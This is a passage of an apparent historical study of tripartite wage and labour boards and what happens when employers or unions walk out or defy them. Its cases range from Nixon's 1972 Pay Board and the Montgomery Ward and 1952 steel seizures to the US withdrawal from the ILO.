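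Negotiated pay rises also shrank. In Bosworth's figures for major union contracts, the average first-year rise was 10.1% in the first half of 1971, 8.4% in the first quarter of 1972 and 6.6% in the second quarter. The four leaders resigned nine days before the second quarter began, so the 6.6% figure covers only the period after they left.

The reconstituted board does not explain the whole fall, because the average had already dropped before the walkout. Several powerful groups, including the coal miners, railway workers and dockworkers, had settled early in the programme, and smaller or regional unions dominated the bargaining later in the year. This shift alone could have lowered the average. Bosworth warned that the statistics did not prove that the controls had slowed wage growth, though he thought the timing was hard to dismiss as coincidence.

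The construction industry offers a rough comparison, because its own stabilization committee, which predated the Pay Board, remained tripartite after the walkout. First-year rises in construction fell from 13.4% in the first half of 1971 to 6.4% in the second quarter of 1972, close to the average for major contracts. But construction rises had started higher, and competition from non-union firms was already pulling them down. The figures give no sign that losing its labour members made the Pay Board less effective over those few months, but they are too crude to rule it out.

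Obedience continued partly because the board did not depend on unions to bring it cases. The law required the largest employers and bargaining units to obtain approval before they raised pay. Unlike the CIO unions of 1941, an AFL-CIO union that ignored the Pay Board could not lawfully collect the rise it had negotiated. In August, five months after the AFL-CIO's president walked out, IBEW Local 1245's *Pay Board Approves PG&E Settlement* (1972) told members that the board had approved their 6% rise at the Californian utility.

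Employers also had a reason to enforce the limit, because a company that wanted to pay less could cite a government rule against paying more. Bosworth thought wage control worked mainly for this reason. He estimated that the board's cuts to contracts had reduced the average wage increase by at most a couple of tenths of a percentage point. The published limit had a much larger effect because it changed what employers offered and what unions expected.

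The Price Commission tried to strengthen this incentive. After the coal settlement, it refused to let companies use wage rises above 5.5% to justify higher prices, even when the Pay Board had approved the rises. Employers who granted larger rises were supposed to pay the excess out of profits, but Bosworth found that they could recover much of it by raising their estimates of other costs.

Labour had also won several of the arguments that might have led to strikes. Besides the arrears from the freeze, Weber listed the aerospace ruling and the definition of the "working poor", whose wages Congress had exempted from control. The Cost of Living Council first set the exemption limit at $1.90 an hour, but the limit rose to $2.75 after a court rejected that figure. Unions could get relief from Congress and the courts without sitting on the board or defying it, and Weber thought they had sensibly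 preferred lobbying to a general strike.

### Finished, or given more time

The three Harvard specialists the Crimson interviewed in March 1972 expected the walkout to have little immediate effect on policy, but they differed about the board's future. James Healy, a professor of industrial relations, said the board would "limp along from now until the election". Edward Livernash of the business school thought it would have broken up sooner or later anyway, and that the walkout might give it "a little longer life".

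Nixon abolished the board in January 1973, about two months after the November election. The next phase of controls was starting, and the Cost of Living Council took over the board's work. *An Appraisal of the Wage-Price Control Program* (Bosworth and Vroman, 1977) describes it as "an essentially public board" from the walkout until then. Healy was nearly right about the date, but "limp" is a harsh word for a board that continued to rule on millions of workers' pay and met almost no open resistance.

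Livernash's view fits the record better, partly because the board never faced a hard year of bargaining. Major contracts covering only 2.8 million workers came up for renewal or reopening in 1972, compared with about 4.75 million in each of the previous two years. Unemployment was high enough to weaken the unions' position. Bosworth expected 1973 to be far more difficult, with many large contracts expiring and fewer grounds for exceptions. The board was gone by then, so nobody found out whether seven members could have imposed a limit on a major union ready to strike.

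Nixon's order therefore shows that a government can keep a board working for some months after one side leaves, if the law already requires people to obey the board and one of the parties gains from enforcing its rules. It does not show that such a board could last for years. To survive, the board also had to give up the claim that workers had helped set the limit on their pay.

### Sweden's employers leave the state agencies

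For decades, Swedish unions and employers both named members to the boards that ran many state agencies, including those responsible for the labour market and workplace safety. The Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) withdrew its representatives in 1991, and the government responded by removing the union representatives as well.

SAF argued that its members shared the blame for policies they could not change, and that their presence gave respectability to a public sector it thought had grown too large. It also argued on constitutional grounds that elected politicians should answer for state agencies and that private interests should not help run them. The confederation had been moving this way for some time. It had recently stopped negotiating wages centrally with the unions and was putting more of its effort into public campaigns and lobbying, where it did not have to compromise.

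In 1992, the centre-right government that had taken office in the autumn of 1991 ended the system under which the organisations held seats on most agency boards. Leaving SAF's seats empty while the unions stayed would have given only one side a voice in the agencies. The government would now choose members to serve as individuals rather than as nominees of an interest group. This suited the government, which shared much of SAF's view of the matter, but the unions lost their seats because SAF had given up its own.

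The employers continued to nominate members of the Labour Court, which decides disputes about collective agreements and employment law. A full bench has seven members, two from the employers' side and two from the employees', so the three neutral members hold the deciding votes. Employers would still have to obey the court's judgments if they left it, whereas SAF could give up its votes on an agency board and try to influence the same policies through ministers, parliament and the press.

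Political scientists such as Leif Lewin and Bo Rothstein have treated SAF's withdrawal as a decisive moment in the decline of Swedish corporatism, the arrangement by which organised interests take part in government. It is harder to say how much power shifted. Both sides went on answering official consultations and lobbying ministers. The agencies had their own staff, budgets and legal duties, so they kept operating and had no trouble making decisions, but in most of them employers and workers no longer shared responsibility.

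### New Zealand's default decision

New Zealand's Labour government tried to prepare for a refusal. Under the Fair Pay Agreements Act of 2022, a union could start bargaining over minimum terms for an entire industry or occupation if 1,000 or 10% of the workers concerned supported it. It could also apply if the workers were poorly paid or otherwise disadvantaged. The agreement would bind every employer in the industry, including those that had taken no part in the talks.

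This required someone to bargain for the employers. The government had planned for BusinessNZ, the country's main business lobby, to do so whenever no other employers' group came forward. BusinessNZ opposed compulsory agreements and declined the role, although the government had offered to pay it. If the scheme had depended on BusinessNZ's consent, employers could have stopped any agreement by not organising.

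The government responded by letting the Employment Relations Authority, a state tribunal that normally settles disputes between employers and employees, fix the terms if no employer side formed. An employers' group could still stay away, but doing so could no longer prevent an agreement.

Whether such a rule gets a party to attend depends on what that party expects the tribunal to decide. Suppose employers think bargaining would produce a 4% rise. If they expect the tribunal to award 6%, they have a good reason to attend. If they expect 3%, they will do better by staying away. The union's incentives are reversed, so if it expects 6% from the tribunal, it may have little interest in making the talks succeed. A default decision works best when both sides find it slightly worse than an agreement, or when neither can predict it.

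BusinessNZ had another reason to refuse, since it hoped the whole system would be abolished. The National Party had promised to repeal the Act, and after it won the 2023 election the new coalition did so that December. Unions had begun the process for several groups, including bus drivers and supermarket workers, but had not completed any agreements. The tribunal never had to fix terms for an absent employer side, so the fallback remains untested. It was meant to keep the scheme working when employers refused to bargain, but it could not prevent repeal.

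### Ireland's committees without a fallback

Ireland's Joint Labour Committees set minimum pay and conditions in certain low-paid industries. Each has equal numbers of employer and worker members and an independent chair. If a committee adopts proposals, they go to the Labour Court and then to a minister, who can turn them into an Employment Regulation Order that binds every employer in the industry. Contract cleaning and security have had such orders.

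The process starts with a committee that both sides are willing to attend. Employers can therefore prevent an order from being proposed by staying away, without having to win a vote or defend a position in public. Hotel employers have done this for years by declining to take part in their committee.

Irish employers also risk little by leaving their seats empty. When there is no order, hotel workers still have the national minimum wage, so the practical default is the lowest rate an employer could lawfully pay anyway. A committee could only set the same rate or a higher one. Under New Zealand's rule, employers could not be sure how the default would compare with a negotiated outcome.

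A group of government officials, employers, unions and academics recommended changes to the committees in October 2022, partly to deal with this refusal to take part. In the same month, the European Union adopted its minimum wage directive, which requires any member state where collective bargaining covers less than 80% of workers to draw up a plan to increase that share. Ireland is well below the threshold. The government must therefore promote bargaining, but hotel owners still don't have to attend a committee. Employers will keep their veto unless Irish law lets someone else make the proposal when they fail to appear.

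## Making a party obey a ruling

Irish hotel employers can keep an order from being proposed by staying away, so they never have one to disobey. When a board can rule without a party's consent, the party may still ignore the ruling. Four American boards faced this problem between 1918 and 1952. All of them relied mainly on persuasion, but what they could use to back it up ranged from a paper emblem to soldiers.

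### The steps of enforcement

A board usually starts by finding out why a party has not complied. Chalmers and Derber (1950), in *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization*, examined the National War Labor Board of 1942–45, where both had worked. Many parties had misunderstood a vague order and complied once the board explained it. Others were angry, and their own leaders persuaded them to comply after a short interval. If a party still refused, the board's labour and industry members pressed it to comply.

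The next option is publicity. The wartime board sometimes held a public hearing at which a party had to show why it should not have to obey. The hearing drew attention to the refusal and gave the board a chance to correct any mistake in its order. Publicity takes few resources, but it works only on a party that cares what the public thinks.

The government can then withdraw a privilege, such as a contract, a supply of scarce materials or the right to display an official emblem. This may also hurt the government, which loses tanks if it cuts off steel to the factory that makes them.

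Referral to the executive passes the case to a minister or president, who has more power than the board but also has other concerns to weigh and may decide to do nothing. In a seizure, the government takes possession of the business and runs it, often through the existing managers. At any stage, the government may ask a judge to order compliance, or the refusing party may ask one to declare the ruling or the seizure unlawful.

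The threat of a sanction works if the refuser expects to lose more by defying the board than by obeying it. If obeying costs *c*, the refuser puts the chance of a sanction at *p*, and the sanction would cost it *s*, then it obeys when

*c* ≤ *p* × *s*.

Suppose obeying a ruling would cost a company $3 million, and the company sees a one-in-five chance that defying it would lead to a seizure costing $10 million. The expected loss from defiance is $2 million, so the company defies the board. If the government then seizes another firm, the company may raise its estimate to one in two, which makes the expected loss $5 million, and it obeys. But the seizure may also show that owners keep their profits and soon get their property back. If the company now expects a seizure to cost only $4 million, the expected loss is $2 million again and it has no reason to obey.

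Some people say that a backstop must be used to be believed, and others say that using it exposes its limits. The formula shows why both claims can be true of the same seizure, since the first is about *p* and the second is about *s*. The figures above are invented, and the formula leaves out patriotism and habit.

### The National Labor Board and the Blue Eagle

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let employers in the same industry fix prices and limit production together. In return, section 7(a) guaranteed their employees the right to organise and to bargain through representatives of their own choosing. Many employers still refused to recognise unions, and strikes spread. In August 1933 Roosevelt created the National Labor Board to mediate disputes and secure compliance with section 7(a). Senator Robert Wagner of New York chaired it, with three members from industry and three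 from labour. The members included Pierre du Pont and the AFL's president, William Green, according to *The Story of the National Labor Relations Board*.

The board could not compel anyone to do anything. The main penalty available was to stop an employer from displaying the Blue Eagle, the emblem of firms taking part in the recovery programme. By June 1934, when the board's authority expired, only four employers had lost the emblem for violating section 7(a), according to an official history by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB).

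The same history credits the National Labor Board with settling 1,019 strikes, averting 498 and settling 1,800 other disputes. Both sides in a strike are usually losing money and may welcome help ending it, so a board can do much of this work without sanctions. Mediation is much harder when an employer objects to dealing with a union at all.

Weirton Steel, which had about 13,000 employees in West Virginia and Ohio, was such an employer. On 22 June 1933, six days after Roosevelt signed the Act, the company announced an employee representation scheme modelled on Bethlehem Steel's. That summer an outside union, the Amalgamated Association of Iron, Steel and Tin Workers, signed up 8,777 Weirton workers. A strike for recognition in late September closed the plants for about two weeks. According to the government, Weirton agreed that the board could hold an election between the union and the company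 scheme, then refused to allow it. The board could do little about this, and the government sued.

Judge Nields ruled for the company in *United States v. Weirton Steel Co* (1935), 17 months after the strike. He had earlier denied a preliminary injunction and then heard 283 witnesses. He decided that manufacturing steel was not interstate commerce, so section 7(a) could not govern Weirton's labour relations. He also thought well of the company's scheme. About 85% of eligible employees had voted in its first elections, and 38 witnesses testified that they had joined the union under pressure, while six said they had joined freely.

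Neither side's numbers show which scheme the workers preferred. The union had cards from about two-thirds of them, but Nields found that only 183 were members in good standing by October 1934. The high turnout was in an election that did not offer the union as a choice. A vote run by the National Labor Board would have shown which scheme the workers preferred, but the company had prevented it. The board had ceased to exist eight months before Nields ruled.

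The Edward G. Budd Manufacturing Company, which made car bodies in Philadelphia, also defied the board that winter by refusing to hold the election it called for. When employees had earlier shown interest in a union, managers presented them with a ready-made "Employee Representation Association". The company organised and paid for the association's first election and gave the representatives $2 a month for attending meetings, according to LexPlug's *Edward G. Budd Manufacturing Co. v. NLRB*, a summary for law students.

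Wagner responded to such defiance in February 1934 with a bill for a permanent tripartite agency that could order employers to stop unfair practices. Management groups opposed the bill, and it failed. Congress instead let Roosevelt set up a board of three public members. That board could not enforce section 7(a) either, though some cooperative employers followed its decisions. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act.

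The National Labor Relations Act followed that summer and created the present board. This board is no longer tripartite, since it has no seats for employers or unions, but it can ask a federal appeals court to enforce its orders. It told Budd to disband its association and reinstate two workers it had fired for supporting a union. Quimbee's *Edward G. Budd Mfg. Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, another student summary, records that the appeals court agreed that Budd had unlawfully dominated the association. The process was slow, and the court's decision came in 1943, ten years after Budd set up the association.

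### The first National War Labor Board

The National War Labor Board, which President Woodrow Wilson established in April 1918, had no legal power to enforce its decisions either, but Wilson was willing to act for it. The board had equal numbers of employer and union representatives. Its joint chairmen were former President William Howard Taft and Frank Walsh, a labour lawyer, whose votes could make a majority when the two sides disagreed.

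The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National War Labor Board* (1922) counts 1,251 cases over 16 months. In 199 of them, both sides had agreed to accept the award, which they could enforce in court like any other contract. In the other 1,052, about five in six, at least one side had refused to submit to arbitration, so the board could only make recommendations.

Western Union was one of the first companies to resist. It fired telegraph workers who joined a union and rejected the board's recommendation to stop. Wilson publicly asked the company to comply, but it refused. When the workers threatened to strike, the government took over all the country's telegraph and telephone lines.

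This overcame the company's defiance and ended its control of the lines, but it did not secure the right that the board had tried to protect, and the union gained little. *Whither Industrial Democracy?* (2014), a study of the dispute, finds that the telegraphers' experience conflicts with histories that stress how wartime intervention helped labour. It argues that federal policy in these years also led directly to the anti-union practices of many employers in the 1920s.

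Smith & Wesson, a gunmaker in Massachusetts, also refused to accept a decision. The War Department promptly took over its plant.

In Bridgeport, Connecticut, a centre of munitions production, workers were the first to refuse. The award there covered 60,000 workers, most of them not in a union, at more than 60 establishments. Machinists who disliked it went on strike. On 13 September 1918 Wilson ordered them back to work. He warned that those who stayed out would get no help finding jobs from the federal employment service, would be barred from local war work for a year, and would lose the draft exemptions they held as munitions workers. They went back, and four days later he wrote to the manufacturers, insisting that they re-employ the strikers they were turning away.

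The threat to the machinists was in some ways harsher than the seizure of a factory, because a machinist could lose his livelihood and be sent to fight, while the owners of Smith & Wesson still owned the company and could hope for compensation. But Wilson acted against both sides within a week, which made it harder for either to claim that he was enforcing the board's decisions only against its own members.

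According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, these cases "firmly established the position of the board", which met little resistance afterwards. New cases rose from 151 in October to 275 in November, which gives some support to this view, since the sanctions had evidently not scared people away.

The war ended on 11 November, however, only two months after the Bridgeport letters. The board had made 74 of its 490 awards by the end of October, so most of its decisions came after the fighting had stopped, when the government had less need of munitions and less reason to seize a plant. From 5 December the board accepted new cases only if both sides submitted them, which kept out the parties most likely to refuse to comply. The board's record shows that sanctions worked at Bridgeport, but it is much weaker evidence that they made other parties comply for long.

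### The second board, with seizure behind it

After Pearl Harbor, union and industry leaders promised no strikes or lockouts, and Roosevelt gave a new National War Labor Board authority to decide their disputes. The board would not normally consider a case during a strike, so a union that wanted a ruling had to send its members back to work.

The board closed 17,650 dispute cases. In over 95% of them, its decision settled the matter without any further threat to production. Chalmers and Derber trace what happened to the most stubborn of the others:

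| Stage | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| A party never complied voluntarily | 200–300 |
| The board referred the case for further action | about 100 |
| The case reached the President | 46 |
| The President's appeal settled it | 6 |
| The President ordered a seizure | 40 |

The government seized property in about one case in 440. Nineteen of the seizures followed an employer's refusal and 21 followed a union's. The board chose not to refer many cases because they were small and had little effect on war production.

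Chalmers and Derber attribute much of the obedience to the board's tripartite membership. Its members often disagreed about a ruling, but once the majority had decided, they condemned defiance unanimously in all but two or three cases. This made it harder for a defiant employer to claim that the board favoured unions, since its employer members usually condemned him too.

Penalties short of seizure had little success. From August 1943 the government could withhold war contracts, materials and new workers from a defiant employer. It could also suspend the parts of a ruling that favoured a defiant union and cancel its members' draft deferments. Officials tried these penalties in only a few cases. Some were of doubtful legality, some did not sway the defiant party, and others would have interrupted the production that the board was trying to protect.

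In 1943 the Senate defeated an amendment that would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction against a party that disobeyed the board. The board itself had advised against court enforcement, because it feared delay and wanted to keep the emphasis on voluntary compliance. When senators proposed to let courts review the board's decisions, its chairman, William Davis, cited a sample of about 100 National Labor Relations Board cases that had taken an average of 232 days from the filing of a petition in court to a decision. Few unions would have kept a promise not to strike if they had to wait nearly eight more months for every disputed ruling.

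Seizure was faster, and work continued or resumed in nearly all the seized plants. If a union had refused to comply, its members were now striking against the government in wartime, and they usually went back to work once the government took over the plant. If an employer had refused, officials ran the plant and applied the board's order themselves.

The government had not always enforced a board's decision after a seizure. In 1941 the Navy took over the Federal Shipbuilding yard after a dispute over the old Mediation Board's recommendation that union members be required to stay in the union during the contract. The Navy ran the yard but avoided carrying out the recommendation. The union had given up the chance to win the clause by striking, and the government did not impose it either. By enforcing the second board's orders after a seizure, officials came close to compulsory arbitration,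 but they also protected the side that had relied on the board.

Even so, enforcement often lasted only as long as the seizure. In 12 of the 19 employer cases, the government had to keep the property until the end of the war because the owner never accepted the order. Seizure was also designed for war industries, and it did not suit every party that refused to comply. When the musicians' union defied the board, the Director of Economic Stabilization decided that the dispute was not harming the war effort enough to justify action.

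### The miners strike against the government

The United Mine Workers, whose dispute had wrecked the Mediation Board in 1941, defied its successor in 1943. Nearly 500,000 miners went on strike that spring under John L. Lewis, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Roosevelt seized the mines in May. The miners held three brief strikes while the government ran the mines.

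The government could take over a mine, but it still needed miners to dig the coal. At one point Roosevelt threatened to draft the strikers into the Army. The dispute ended only after the Secretary of the Interior negotiated an agreement with the union. As in 1941, Lewis got terms from someone else that he could not get from the board. The board approved the agreement while a strike was still on, the only significant exception to its rule against considering cases during a strike. According to the museum's account, the miners won most of their demands.

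Other unions had reasons not to copy the miners. Few had as much power over the war economy, and most had leaders who wanted to keep the no-strike promise. The number of strikes in disputes that came before the board rose from 1,439 in 1943 to 1,629 in 1944, but the working days lost in them fell from 11.3 million to 4.9 million.

Congress responded to the coal strikes by strengthening enforcement through the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943, usually called the Smith–Connally Act. The Act gave the President clear statutory power to seize war plants. It penalized strikes in seized plants and required unions to give 30 days' notice before striking. Roosevelt vetoed the bill because he thought it would stimulate unrest, but Congress overrode his veto. A writer in the *CIO News* complained that the Act encouraged strikes by specifying when workers could call them. The government invoked the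 penalties only once, against a few local leaders.

### Montgomery Ward

The most famous seizure under the Act was that of Montgomery Ward, a retailer with 78,000 employees, more than 600 shops and two-fifths of the country's mail-order trade. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested trade unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes how his conflict with the board developed.

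In 1942 Avery refused to accept the terms the board had set for workers at his central Chicago warehouse unless the President personally told him to. Roosevelt did, and Avery gave way under protest. A year later he refused to renew the contract or recognise the union, which the company said no longer represented most of the workers. The board ordered the company to keep the existing terms until an election could settle the question. Roosevelt (1944) said in *Excerpts from the Press Conference* that the board's vote was unanimous, so its industry members had also voted against the company.

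Montgomery Ward still refused, and on 12 April 1944 the union went on strike. The board voted unanimously again, this time to recommend seizure. Roosevelt first tried persuasion once more. He announced an election within 30 days, asked the strikers to return to work and asked the company to extend the contract until the vote. The workers went back, but the company refused.

Montgomery Ward's lawyers had a serious argument. The Act gave the board authority only over disputes that might substantially interfere with the war effort, and they said most of the company's business had nothing to do with the war. They also cited the section that let the President seize a plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of useful goods. The company mostly sold and delivered goods that others had made.

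Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that the company supplied the country's farmers and that one of its divisions made aircraft parts. The company had also obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce materials by describing itself as essential to the war. Biddle also made the much broader claim that, even without the Act, the President's constitutional powers in wartime allowed him to take reasonable steps against labour disputes that threatened the war effort.

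Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9438*, issued on 25 April 1944, directed the Secretary of Commerce to take over the company's Chicago properties and run them on the terms the board had ordered. Officials arrived the next day, followed by a marshal, eight deputies and more than 40 soldiers. Avery refused to cooperate, and on 27 April Biddle had two soldiers carry him out of the building. A news photograph of the nearly 70-year-old executive, arms folded, in the soldiers' grip ran on front pages across the country.

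Publicity, which is supposed to pressure the refusing party, now worked against the government. In a Gallup poll released on 6 May, about 60% of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. Both houses of Congress started investigations, and a senator from Roosevelt's own party asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler". Meanwhile, Avery was still managing much of the business by telephone.

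The workers voted on 9 May, and the government gave up the properties that day. Roosevelt had told reporters that the election would end the case whichever side won, because the company had said it would continue the contract if the union had a majority. The union won, but Avery went on resisting the board.

On 20 May the government seized one of the company's factories, the Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois, under *Executive Order 9443* (American Presidency Project). Unlike the April order, this one described the plant as "equipped for the manufacture and production" of articles for the war and cited a specific statute. The company's best objection, that it was a shop and not a factory, could not apply to the Hummer plant.

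The second main seizure came on 27 December 1944, when the government took over the company's operations in nine cities, including Chicago again, after a strike at its Detroit shops. This time the government also asked a court to declare that it had acted lawfully and to issue an injunction supporting the seizure. A district judge rejected both Biddle's reading of the Act and his constitutional argument, but a divided appeals court reversed the decision. It held that "production" included handling and transporting goods, so it did not need to decide how far the President's own powers went.

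The company appealed to the Supreme Court. On 18 October 1945, with the war over, the government returned the properties. The following month the Court agreed to hear the case, but it set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won on the Act. The dismissal left the government, after 18 months of trouble, with no precedent to help it against the next executive who defied it as Avery had.

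The board's order did apply while officials were running the company, so the workers were better off than if Roosevelt had done nothing. Chalmers and Derber argue more generally that voluntary compliance would have broken down if the government had not dealt with the few parties that openly refused, but they concede that seizure "appeared much more absolute and final than it really was". The concession is more persuasive because both had served on the board's staff and might be expected to defend its methods.

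They also found that non-compliance grew more serious towards the end of the war, particularly in industries not closely tied to the war effort. Avery's example may have encouraged this, since he had shown that an employer could hold out for years and keep his company. But victory was also in sight, and appeals to patriotism meant less to shopkeepers than to aircraft manufacturers. The timing fits both explanations, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

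### The steel seizure of 1952

President Truman tried to use seizure again during the Korean War, without a statute like Smith–Connally to authorize it. On 22 December 1951, with steel contracts about to expire, he asked the Wage Stabilization Board to recommend a fair settlement between the United Steelworkers and the industry. Labour members had walked out of this tripartite board earlier that year and returned after Truman rebuilt it. In his letter (Truman Library, 1951), he named ten companies, including US Steel, Bethlehem and Youngstown Sheet & Tube, and asked both sides to keep steel production going in the meantime.

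The union postponed its strike. On 22 March 1952 the board recommended a wage increase and a modified union shop. The companies rejected the terms. They objected to the union shop and wanted to raise steel prices by more than the government would allow. The union prepared to strike, and on 8 April Truman seized the mills.

The Smith–Connally Act had expired, and the national emergency procedure in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 did not include seizure. That procedure let Truman ask a court to forbid a strike for up to 80 days while a committee prepared a report. The Steelworkers had already worked for 99 days after their contracts began to expire. An injunction would have made them wait again because the companies had rejected the board's terms.

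Truman therefore relied on the President's inherent powers, as Biddle had in his broader 1944 argument. According to Waxman and Weitzman, the government's lawyers copied most of the part of their Montgomery Ward briefs on inherent powers almost word for word.

On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority read Taft–Hartley as excluding seizure. The justices disagreed about what the Montgomery Ward case had shown. Felix Frankfurter, who voted with the majority, treated that seizure as only an exercise of the wartime Act. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, quoted Biddle's opinion with approval. Vinson had advised Biddle on the seizures in 1944 as Director of Economic Stabilization. Neither justice had a Supreme Court ruling on the Montgomery Ward seizure to cite, because the Court had not decided the case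 before the war ended.

The government returned the mills, and the Steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks. Congress had lost patience with the Wage Stabilization Board, and at the end of June it took away the board's power to recommend settlements. The union and the companies settled at the White House on 24 July. The workers got a wage increase and a modified union shop, much as the board had recommended in March, and the companies got a larger increase in steel prices than the government had first offered.

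The board did fairly well if judged by whether the refusing party eventually complied, since the companies accepted terms close to the board's. But they held out for four months and were compensated for giving in, and the board had lost its role in disputes before they settled.

The steel case is strong evidence that a government can weaken its power to seize plants by using it. In March 1952 the companies could not be sure whether a President could seize their mills in peacetime or in an undeclared war. Truman might have preserved that doubt by only threatening seizure, although the threat would have become less credible once the union struck. After the Supreme Court ruled against him in June, every employer knew that he could not seize mills without a statute. The wartime seizures did less damage to the power, even when they failed, because Congress had authorised them from 1943 and officials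 could usually keep the plants running. A board that expects to need seizure should therefore ask for legislation before any party refuses to comply. The government should also choose its first target carefully, because a munitions factory whose owner had defied a unanimous ruling was a much better target than a mail-order company.

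## Negotiating a party's return

Even a government that can seize a factory cannot force a union leader to attend meetings and defend the results to his members, so it has to offer him something to do so. The parties that stayed usually received nothing for staying, and they will compare that with the offer.

### What a board can offer

Extra seats are the most visible concession, and their effect depends on who else gets them. On a board with five members from each group, like the original Pay Board, the workers or the employers need three public members to win a vote. If the government brings the workers back with two extra seats, a majority rises from eight votes to nine. The workers then need only two public members, while the employers need four. Giving every group two more seats would barely change the balance, but it would make room for a federation that had no seat.

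Giving the board wider powers gives a party more reason to attend, because the board then decides more of what that party cares about. It also disadvantages anyone who preferred to settle those matters elsewhere. Changing from majority voting to consensus protects the returning party from being outvoted, but it also gives every other party a veto, and the board may end up deciding very little.

A review by outsiders or a new committee lets both sides change their positions without admitting that they gave way. It has few drawbacks if it is genuine. But if the government and the party that refused to comply have already agreed on the result, the parties that stayed will discover that they were left out of the real negotiation.

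Reopening the ruling that caused the walkout is usually the most harmful offer, because it penalizes those who complied with it. In the next case, the government avoided reopening the ruling.

### The Wage Stabilization Board in 1951

President Truman's Wage Stabilization Board began with nine members, three each from labour, industry and the public. Early in 1951, during the Korean War, the government froze wages, and the board had to decide how far they could rise once the freeze was relaxed.

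The industry members proposed a ceiling of 8% above the wages of January 1950, with pensions and other fringe benefits counted towards it. The public members persuaded them to accept 10%, with a promise to review wages again in the spring. The labour members wanted 12%, not counting fringe benefits. They lost by six votes to three in February and walked out.

The three had the backing of the United Labor Policy Committee, formed by the AFL, the CIO and the railway unions, which told them to hold firm. According to TIME, whose report was openly hostile to the unions, the committee's complaints went well beyond the 10%. The committee called the price controls "a cynical hoax", said the tax programme favoured the rich, and objected that businessmen held all the senior posts in the mobilization programme. Charles Wilson, who ran that programme, offered a union man a senior post in his office,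 but one appointment would not address the complaints about taxes and prices.

TIME thought the walkout had halted half of the government's machinery for controlling prices and wages. The government could still announce a wage limit, and it soon put the 10% ceiling into force, but it had lost the people who might have persuaded unions to accept it. Emil Rieve, one of the three who had walked out, left Washington to lead a strike of 70,000 woollen workers. The car workers considered themselves free to strike if the formula did not allow cost-of-living clauses, and the walkout made a railway dispute harder to settle.

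To end the impasse, Truman turned to a new committee, the National Advisory Board on Mobilization Policy, on which union leaders sat alongside business, farm and public members. Despite objections from its business members, the committee recommended a larger wage board with power over labour disputes. Truman adopted the recommendation four days later, on 21 April, in an order that quoted it in full, so he could present the change as the advice of a representative body.

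Truman Library's *Executive Order 10233* gave the board 18 members, six from each group. The board could take a dispute that threatened defence work if both parties submitted it, or if the President considered it a substantial threat to the defence effort and referred it. In either case the board could only recommend a settlement, unless both parties had agreed in advance to be bound. Any wage terms had to be consistent with the stabilization policy.

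The new seats gave labour almost no additional voting power. It held a third of the seats on both the old board and the new one, and on both it needed two-thirds of the public members to win a vote. It did find it slightly easier to block measures. Because the new board had an even number of members, labour and half of the public members could force a tie, whereas on the old board labour had needed two of the three public members. The extra seats were probably more useful for seating people from several unions.

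The order did not raise the 10% ceiling either. It kept existing regulations in force unless they conflicted with its own terms. When the labour members came back that spring, they had won the power over disputes but had not overturned the ruling that prompted them to leave.

### Who gained from the new powers

Unions gained most. If an employer refused to bargain over a union shop, for example, the union could now hope for a public recommendation in its favour from a board the President had appointed. Previously, the board had dealt with wage limits, which mainly meant refusing what unions asked for.

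Employers had kept their seats and voted for the compromise, but it gave the board power over matters they wanted kept out of government hands. They did not walk out in turn. Business organisations took their case to Congress, which removed the board's power over disputes after the steel seizure of 1952, just over 14 months after it was granted.

The new powers in the April order affected the form of the steel crisis more than whether there would be one. They led to a conflict in which employers defied a board and the government was committed to the board's terms. The dispute reached the board through the President's power of referral, and one of the recommendations that the companies most resented, the union shop, had nothing to do with controlling inflation. But the steel contracts would have expired in December 1951 whatever the board's powers were, and the companies would still have wanted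 a price rise that the government was unwilling to allow. Without the order, Truman would have had to choose earlier between a strike and a court injunction.

Truman got a working board for about a year of the war, a better result than Nixon achieved with the Pay Board of 1972, which never won back the union leaders who left it. But Truman's board, unlike Nixon's, provoked Congress into cutting its powers.

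### The United States leaves the ILO

The International Labour Organization is the largest tripartite body, with 187 member states. Each state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference, where they vote separately. The organization depends on governments for its money, and in the 1970s the United States paid a quarter of its budget.

In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the ILO the two years' notice of withdrawal that its constitution requires. In his letter he complained that employer and worker delegates from communist countries were not independent of their governments, so tripartism had become partly fictional. He also complained that the organisation criticised some countries' labour abuses and ignored others', condemned states without following its own procedures, and spent too much time on political quarrels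 unrelated to labour. The ILO's conference had admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer that summer, which angered the AFL-CIO in particular. Its leader, George Meany, who had walked out of the Pay Board three years earlier, wanted the United States to leave the ILO.

President Carter let the US notice of withdrawal take effect in November 1977, although allied governments had asked him to wait. The ILO cut its programmes and staff, and extra contributions from other members replaced only part of the lost US funding.

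The United States returned to the ILO in February 1980. By then the conference had provided for secret ballots, which made it easier for a delegate to vote against his government's wishes. A resolution condemning Israel had failed, and ILO bodies had examined complaints about trade union rights in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Carter cited progress of this kind when he announced the return.

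The United States got no extra votes, and the PLO kept its observer status. As in 1951, the party that had refused to comply returned without getting the decision that triggered the crisis reversed. Most of the changes were also easy to defend to the members that had stayed, since secret ballots and even-handed inquiries were available to everyone. The Soviet bloc lost the most, because it had benefited from the old practices. It could reasonably argue that the ILO had given the American complaints more attention because the United States supplied a quarter of the budget.

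Money only partly explains the result. Many Western governments and the international union movement shared the United States' complaints and could vote for changes while it was outside the organization. A member that leaves few allies behind has much less bargaining power, however much it used to pay.

### The employers and the right to strike

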